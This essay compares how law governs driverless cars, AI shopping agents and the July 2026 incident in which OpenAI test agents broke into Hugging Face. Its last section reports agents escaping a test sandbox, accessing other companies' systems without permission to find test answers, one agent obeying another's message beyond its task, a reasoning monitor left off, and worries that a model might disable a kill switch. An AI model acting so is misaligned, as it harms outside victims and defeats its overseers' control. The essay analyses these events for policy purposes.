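Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a car may drive itself on British roads, the government must authorise it and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat, ready to take over when asked, cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If a car needs no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

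An earlier Act, from 2018, makes the insurer pay a victim of a self-driving car first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the government or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. That offence would clearly cover an omission like Cruise's.

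The Act sets a higher standard than the one used in the American studies. Its safety principles must be written with the aim of making cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, while the average in Waymo's comparison includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Most of this depends on detailed regulations. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to start the full system in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, British courts will not apply the main provisions for some time, so the Act is better evidence that the system is well designed than that it works.

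### Driverless cars and the four tests

Waymo passes the first test easily because it develops the software, owns the cars and runs the service. Responsibility was less clear when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company, but a fully driverless car has no safety driver to charge.

On the second test, Waymo can change how all its cars behave, and Alphabet can pay for almost any crash. But liability gave Waymo little reason to fix the construction-zone fault, because nobody was hurt and nobody could sue. Waymo had a reason to fix it because the DMV had power over its permit, much as steamboat owners who could not pay damages had a reason to act because they could lose their licences.

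The third test gives a mixed result. The DMV closed the freeways to Waymo two days after three cars entered roadworks near Burlingame, while Congress took decades to regulate boilers effectively. But Waymo's first freeway fix failed within months, and its school bus fix may have failed too. The fleet is also growing quickly. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. A fault that affects one car in a thousand each week will occur more often as the fleet grows, even if the software gets no worse.

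Regulators have mostly kept doing their own jobs, as the fourth test requires. They have investigated companies and suspended or restricted their operations, and NHTSA is now checking whether a remedy worked instead of accepting the company's word. They are weaker at getting information. Without another agency's help, the DMV might have taken much longer to find out what Cruise had not disclosed.

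### Why a car is easier to govern than a software agent

A police officer who sees a driverless car break the law can read its number plate and identify the company. The car is also in one place at a time, under the authority of one state. California's emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. By contrast, an AI agent that breaks into a computer may leave no sign of who runs it, and its user, its developer and the victim may be in different countries.

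Driverless fleets are also hard to expand quickly. Waymo has to buy each car, equip it with sensors and find somewhere to park it, which gives regulators time to notice a fault before the fleet doubles. Other motorists see what the cars do and film it, whereas the victim of an agent that breaks into a computer system may not notice for months. Police have recorded human crashes for decades, so researchers can work out whether driverless cars are safer, but nobody keeps comparable records of how often human assistants overspend a budget or misread a contract.

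Waymo could halt freeway driving in every city because it controls the whole fleet. Other companies may instead sell driverless cars to private owners, some of whom may delay updates or tamper with the software. A regulator would then be unable to stop every car by dealing with a single operator. Britain's Act prepares for this by keeping a company responsible for how the car drives after someone else has bought it.

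## Shopping agents and the law of contract and computer access

A shopping agent finds products, fills baskets and pays for them on a user's behalf. A website may not be able to tell the agent from the user, because the agent has no identifier comparable to a driverless car's number plate. Disputes about these agents have mostly fallen under old, general laws. Contract law determines whether a purchase binds the user, computer-crime law helps determine who may enter a website, and payment rules determine who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

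### Contracts that no person read

Companies' computers were sending each other orders decades before anyone sold an AI agent. In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states, covered such orders in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. A program and a person can also form one if the person freely does something they have reason to know will complete the deal, such as clicking a "buy" button. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

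The drafters' official comment describes such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. It also anticipates programs that learn from experience and leaves courts to adapt the definition to them. If a user's agent orders a blue sofa, the user is therefore probably bound by the purchase.

Mistakes are harder to deal with when a customer uses an agent. Under section 10, someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's program can sometimes cancel the transaction if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. This protects a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, but it does not clearly protect one whose own agent makes the same mistake.

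The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this gap in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The model law also offers legislators a rule that the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. Under that rule, a shop could not hold a user to an agent's offer of $9,000 for a $90 kettle, but it could probably hold the user to $120. The model law has no force until a legislature enacts it.

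Courts may struggle to determine what a party knew when both sides used programs to make a contract. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading firm's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, calling the price an obvious mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the firm's programmer had known and intended, found no knowledge of a mistake, and upheld the contracts. This approach suits a program whose author chose the prices, but an AI agent may settle on a price or tactic that nobody considered in advance.

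### The chatbot that misquoted a fare

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and Air Canada refused his claim.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

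The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It did not decide whether a chatbot can make a binding promise, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The facts were simple, because the airline had put its own chatbot on its own website.

### What agency law expects of an agent

A person who buys things for someone else is usually, legally, an agent, and the person they buy for is the principal. Under American agency law, the principal must honour a deal in three main situations. The first is actual authority, where the principal's words or conduct gave the agent good reason to think the deal was allowed. The second is apparent authority, where the principal's conduct gave the seller good reason to think so. The third is ratification, where the principal approves the deal afterwards,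 for example by knowingly keeping the goods.

Suppose a gallery owner tells a buyer to spend at most $10,000 on a painting. The auction house has dealt with this buyer for years and does not know about the limit. If the buyer bids $15,000, the owner must pay but can recover the loss from the buyer, who broke a duty to follow instructions. If instead the auction house had no good reason to believe the buyer had authority to bid that much, the owner owes nothing. The auction house may then be able to sue the buyer for claiming authority the buyer did not have.

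In both versions, somebody has a claim against the agent, but software has no money and cannot be sued. When a shopping agent overspends, the loss therefore stays with the user or the shop unless one of them can recover it from the company behind the agent, whose terms of service may limit what it has to pay.

A human agent also owes the principal care and loyalty, and must hand over any secret commission. Software owes no such duties, and it is unclear whether the company that supplies it owes the user loyalty. This matters because merchants may pay the supplier. In September 2025 OpenAI said that merchants would pay it a fee on purchases made inside ChatGPT, but promised that the fee would not affect which products users saw. A human broker would normally need the client's informed consent to take such a payment. A legislature could put the same duty on suppliers without making software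 a legal person.

Law professor Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that software design can control AI agents better than rules control human agents. Programs interact through interfaces that can reject requests. A payment interface, for example, can refuse any order above $500 before money moves, whereas an employer whose employee overspends has to sue afterwards. Desai and Riedl would also design agents to let users step in before an action they might regret. They oppose legal personhood for AI and would keep humans responsible.

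They are right about duties that a designer can turn into a number or a list. Knight Capital's $2 million limit would have worked better than any lawsuit if the firm had connected it. Loyalty is harder to enforce this way, because a payment interface cannot detect whether an agent chose a hotel for its quality or for the commission. Many agents also avoid special interfaces and click through ordinary web pages as a person would. The most important American case so far involves an agent of this kind.

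### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet. The browser's optional agent, the Assistant, can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products to operate in its store. A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

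Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing the agent's activity and violating the store's Conditions of Use. It sued in November. Perplexity replied that Amazon did not believe in a customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", according to Payments Dive.

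Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. For the federal claim, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, lacked authorisation or went beyond it, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

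Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, considered a company that used customers' Facebook accounts with their consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this decision a platform may shut out such a company even if users have shared their passwords. A company that keeps using the accounts after receiving a cease-and-desist letter breaks the CFAA.

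On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's (MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). The order barred Perplexity's agents from those accounts and told the company to destroy the data it had collected there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). It never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal (law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026).

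### "A tool, not a person"

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that a user might, in effect, be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

On 4 August 2026 the three judges cancelled the injunction. Their decision depends on how Comet handles a request. Rijo (2026) describes this process in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

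1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser, running on the user's own computer, contacts Amazon.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges found the clearest account of this in a brief from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and four other organisations, including Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

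Judge Milan Smith's opinion starts from the word "whoever" in the CFAA, which means a person or an organisation such as a company. The Assistant could not break the law because it is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity, as a company, could break it, but its servers sent instructions to the user's computer and never entered Amazon's, so it was the user who accessed Amazon. Commentators have quoted the phrase about tools more often, but the route the data took mattered more to the outcome.

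The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

The claim under the California statute failed for the same reason, although that statute also covers anyone who causes unauthorised access. This is the least convincing part of the ruling. Perplexity's servers choose the next step on the page, so Perplexity arguably helps to cause the access.

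The judges also thought an injunction would do more harm than good. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer, but the court considered this argument weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns did not persuade the judges either. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

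### What the court left open

Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims. Their interpretation of "access" covered two statutes and one product, and relied on the evidence so far. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs.

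Cooley notes that a company could still be liable if its agent had more autonomy or if its servers communicated directly with the website. OpenAI's Operator, for example, used a browser that ran on OpenAI's computers, so it would not have had the same protection. The ruling also offers little guidance on agents that break into computers without any user asking them to, as happened in July 2026.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to the legal writer Yona. Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court denied the request on 10 September.

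Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did contact its store directly, the main reason for the August ruling will no longer hold. Amazon also now relies more on contract law. The district court still has to establish how the Assistant works, whether Perplexity broke or helped customers to break any agreement, and what Amazon lost.

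### Where this leaves users and platforms

The ruling protects Perplexity by making its users responsible for the access. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users themselves. The court's reasoning about lenity makes this less likely, but the court confirms in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Amazon has little to gain from suing its customers, but it could close their accounts.

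A contract claim against Perplexity is more complicated. The customers accepted Amazon's Conditions of Use, so Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also accepted them or wrongly induced customers to break them. Such claims can succeed. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ eventually accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

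Goldman sees no easy answer to whether websites should be able to ban agents. If any website could ban them in its terms and sue over violations, people would have to check those terms before using everyday software. But websites need to keep out hostile programs, though they tend to claim more power than that requires.

Websites can also block agents without going to court. They can look for behaviour typical of programs, limit how often a visitor makes requests, or ask for proof that a human is present. On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Constantin reports that Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and apparently stores customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse cannot see passwords. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's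 and OpenAI's agents too.

Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to respect a shop's decision not to take part. An agent ID of the kind proposed earlier would help agents operate openly. But Amazon also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because a user who shops through an agent sees fewer of its advertisements and recommendations. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the dispute in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, which it began testing in April 2025, buys from other companies' websites on customers' behalf.

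### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Liability under payment rules depends mainly on whether the cardholder authorised the payment and whether the shop delivered what the customer ordered. American law limits a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Debit-card rules also treat payments by someone to whom the customer gave the card as authorised, until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Regulators wrote these rules with relatives and employees in mind. A user who gives an agent a card number will find it hard to claim that a purchase was unauthorised just because the agent chose badly.

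Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own rules for moving losses between banks and shops. A cardholder's bank can reverse a payment through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop's bank and usually from the shop. The table applies the general rules to an American credit card.

| What went wrong | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used the card number online | The shop |
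| A thief used it, but the cardholder's bank had verified the buyer's identity | The cardholder's bank |
| The shop sent nothing, or sent the wrong item | The shop |
| A fake shop took the money and vanished | The fake shop's bank, if the cardholder disputes the payment in time |
| The agent ordered the wrong item and the shop delivered it | The cardholder, unless the shop accepts a return or the agent's supplier pays |

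Fake shops are a danger for agents. In August 2025 researchers at Guardio, a security company, built a copy of Walmart's website and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking the user to confirm. In others it treated the site as suspicious or left the payment to the user. Both agents and the tools for making fake websites have improved since then.

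Payment companies are trying to prevent such disputes or make them easier to settle. Visa and Mastercard announced systems for agents in April 2025. These systems replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can tie to one agent and to limits the user sets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which followed in September, adds digitally signed records of what the user asked for and what the agent put in the basket. If a user approved running shoes for up to $120 and the agent paid $180, the records would show that it had exceeded the limit. If the agent paid $110 for a pair the user disliked, they would show only that it had followed a vague instruction. The records are good evidence of what happened, but the networks' rules and the supplier's contract still determine who has to refund the customer.

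When a shopping agent buys the wrong thing, the simplest remedy is often to send it back. Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online orders within 14 days without giving a reason, though not flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates. American federal law gives online shoppers no such general right, but it requires airlines to let customers who book at least a week before departure either cancel within 24 hours or hold a fare for that long without paying.

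### Shopping agents and the four tests

Contract law does well on the first test because someone, usually the user, is responsible for what an agent buys. Responsibility for an agent's access to a website is less settled. After the August ruling, hacking law seems to make the user responsible, but Amazon may struggle to find out which customers are using an agent that does not identify itself.

The law is weakest on the second test. A user who pays for an agent's mistake has good reason to avoid it, but can do little beyond setting limits and checking baskets, and checking every basket defeats the purpose of having an agent. The supplier can quickly change the software for all its users, but hacking law now gives a supplier like Perplexity less reason to do so, and agency law's duty of loyalty does not clearly apply to it.

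On the third test, UETA was early, as it provided for contracts between programs more than two decades before AI agents went on sale. The courts have been slower. Perplexity allegedly got around Amazon's barrier in a day, but the first appeal ruling came nine months after Amazon sued, and the main questions are still open.

The Ninth Circuit decided the dispute in front of it and left wider policy to others, as is a court's job. In the meantime, Amazon, which competes with the companies that make shopping agents, decides which agents may use the largest online store in the United States.

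## AI agents that broke into other companies in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into companies' computers without being asked to, whereas Perplexity's shopping agent had entered Amazon's store at a customer's request. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and, between 9 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers.

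### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face itself found the intruder, using AI to sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had shut the intruder out, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. When its staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack records, the models' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers.

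OpenAI found out later. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and the next day they linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the models were its own (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent use an unauthorised message board and had found instances of forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. The company already had software that monitors what models write while they reason, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

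OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check the records of its own tests. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

More cases became public in September, and the companies did not disclose all of them. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in the spring and that the company had declined to disclose it. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that independent researchers then identified at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

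### Intent in American hacking law

The CFAA, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, defines several crimes that might cover these break-ins. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, lists the main ones, and each depends on what a person meant to do.

| Crime | What the person must have intended | Difficulty in OpenAI's case |
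|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | To access the computer without authorisation | Nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face |
| Fraud | To defraud someone | The agents tried to cheat on a test, but no employee planned a fraud |
| Sending harmful code | To cause damage | No employee sent the code or wanted the damage |
| Reckless damage | To access the computer without authorisation, though not to damage it | Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access |

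Cohen and colleagues think the last of these offers a plausible case, because a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks could be recklessly ignoring a known risk. But they leave out the first part of the crime. A prosecutor must show that someone intentionally entered the computer before recklessness about the damage becomes relevant.

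The precedents they cite have the same weakness. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. He argued that he had not meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. In a 2021 case, car owners sued Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

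Since the *New York Central* case of 1909, American courts have treated employees' intentions as their company's. OpenAI published some of the reasoning its agents wrote during the attack, including one agent's remark that using a leaked Hugging Face credential was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that in an email, a prosecutor could use it as evidence of the company's intent. But an AI agent is not an employee, and the Ninth Circuit had just called one a tool in the Amazon case, so a court might not treat the agents' intentions as OpenAI's.

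Prosecutors might instead combine what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court allowed in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. One OpenAI team knew in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and another restarted the tests in July. Together, these facts are good evidence that the company ran a risk it could have recognised, but they do not show that anyone wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

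Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only over a violation of the Act, so they face much the same problem with intent. The Act expressly bars claims for negligent software design. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The executive order may lead to more cases, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

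British law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person is guilty only if they intend to gain access to a computer and know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers people who recklessly damage the working of a computer, but only if they know their act is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether Parliament should make it a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently.

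### Suing for carelessness

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a foreseeable loss that the law compensates.

The evidence of carelessness is unusually good because OpenAI published it. After the attack, the company found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI had a reason to leave some of these out, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. But that does not justify running the models without a monitor to read their reasoning as they worked. OpenAI already owned the monitoring software, and using it would not have made the models worse at hacking.

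Foreseeability would be more disputed. Mishcon de Reya expects the attention the attack received to make it harder for the next company in this position to claim it was surprised. OpenAI might already have trouble claiming this because of what its own team saw in May.

Another obstacle is that American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss when the defendant's carelessness injured nobody and damaged no property. Much of Hugging Face's loss was probably staff time and the cost of outside investigators. The company could argue that servers it had to rebuild were damaged property, but it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

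Other victims may lack evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety laws, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the design, training and safety choices are "locked inside" a few developers' laboratories. It proposes strict liability for the most powerful systems if they cause catastrophic harm. This intrusion did little lasting damage, so it probably would not count as catastrophic.

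The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face much either. It makes software developers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Hennis (2026) notes in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that the directive covers injury, damage to a person's property and the loss of data not used for work. The model mainly responsible for the July attack never reached the market, and the victim was a business.

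### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued under California law, OpenAI could not avoid responsibility by saying that the agents had acted by themselves.

AB 316 has less effect than this suggests. It mainly rules out the kind of argument that the tribunal rejected in the Air Canada chatbot case. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or should share the blame with someone else. Hugging Face would still have to prove its case, and OpenAI could use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agents to do this. The statute does not affect criminal charges.

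### Whose tool is an agent when nobody asked?

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, said in September that he would resist describing agents as actors with wills of their own. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Hennis, Ferguson added that when companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews showed that the systems were following instructions. OpenAI described its own incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions that "no human directed".

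Both descriptions are partly true because the instruction was so general. OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking problems, but it did not tell them to look for the answers in another company's computers. Hadfield and Koh anticipated this difficulty with their example of a user who asks an agent for a million dollars.

Tracing the instructions can also lead back to another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a second agent posted a message telling it to. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to an investigation by the AI evaluator METR that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises. A court would learn little about who should pay by working out which agent gave the decisive order.

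Ownership is a better guide in this case. OpenAI developed the models, set the task and ran the agents on its own computers, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user. Future cases may involve three different parties, or a model that someone downloaded and changed. The developer might then know what the model could do, but only the deployer would know what it had permission to access.

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have drawn on old English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held responsible for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). They compare a safe system with a clear owner to a pet dog, and a dangerous one that nobody controls to a wolf.

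The comparison is useful because the traditional common-law rule makes owners pay for harm done by a dog they know to be dangerous, even if they were careful. OpenAI ran the test because it knew its models could hack. Farrar uses the Hugging Face attack to illustrate the wolves, but those agents had an owner. OpenAI shut down the tests and quarantined the main model once it found out what had happened. A better example of a wolf would be an agent that keeps copying itself onto stolen computers after its owner has tried to stop it.

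### Prosecute or learn?

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped, and suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. His point about unequal treatment is fair, but the Morris comparison is legally weaker because Morris intended his program to spread.

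The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, uses the worm to argue for the opposite response. It regards the attack as a normal accident of a complicated technology, and argues that the 1988 accident, which happened at home, gave institutions the chance to prepare for deliberate attacks. But the authorities were able to both punish Morris and learn from the worm. Morris received probation, community service and a fine, and within weeks of the worm the government paid for a new computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University.

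There is some evidence that openness worked in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its cooperation. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found two victims that had not known about the break-ins. If OpenAI had expected criminal charges, its lawyers might have advised it to publish much less.

That argument would be stronger if OpenAI had disclosed the attack first, but Hugging Face had already announced it and AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose its agents' use of the website for weeks, when no victim had gone public. These cases support a legal duty to report such incidents, with heavy penalties for concealment, more than they support relying on goodwill. California regulators took a similar approach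 to Cruise, which lost its permits partly for not disclosing what its car had done.

### Outside reviews and the Kill Switch Act

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its account of the attack. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August. OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold at that date. It also introduced a rule that staff should respond to the most serious alerts by stopping the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These reviews gave the public far more information than it had before, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, and no government agency was responsible for checking their work.

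Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Semafor points out that a capable model might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere.

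A switch would not have helped before 19 July, because OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to shut down. The bill's reporting rules would probably not have covered the attack either. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report only certain events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only when these happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain why it fits the attack so poorly.

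The law professor Kate Klonick thinks that talk of escaping machines has led legislators towards the wrong remedy. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) treats the attack as an ordinary corporate failure by a company that switched off its safeguards and built its test environment badly. She would require incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to outsiders. Her account may underrate the agents' capabilities, since they found previously unknown flaws. But her remedies do not depend on how capable the agents were, and they would apply inside the laboratory, where this attack started.

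### Bills on liability and licensing

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts this with law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable. The administration's plan therefore depends on liability that may not exist in such cases.

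Two bills would create it. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the CFAA. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). This would avoid the problem of intent. OpenAI plainly knew what its models could do, so a case like July's would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

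The second is Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make developers strictly liable and make it easier for outsiders to sue them (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, though he thought existing state law could already support some claims (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

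Three broader proposals would set up a federal regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Relevance to an attack during internal testing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations might reveal the danger beforehand |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Limited, because the main model was never meant for release |
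| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended actions against outsiders | Strong, because evaluators could watch the tests and victims could sue |

None of the three had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to fixing what went wrong in July, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### The FTC, the states and export controls

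The FTC acted without waiting for Congress. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

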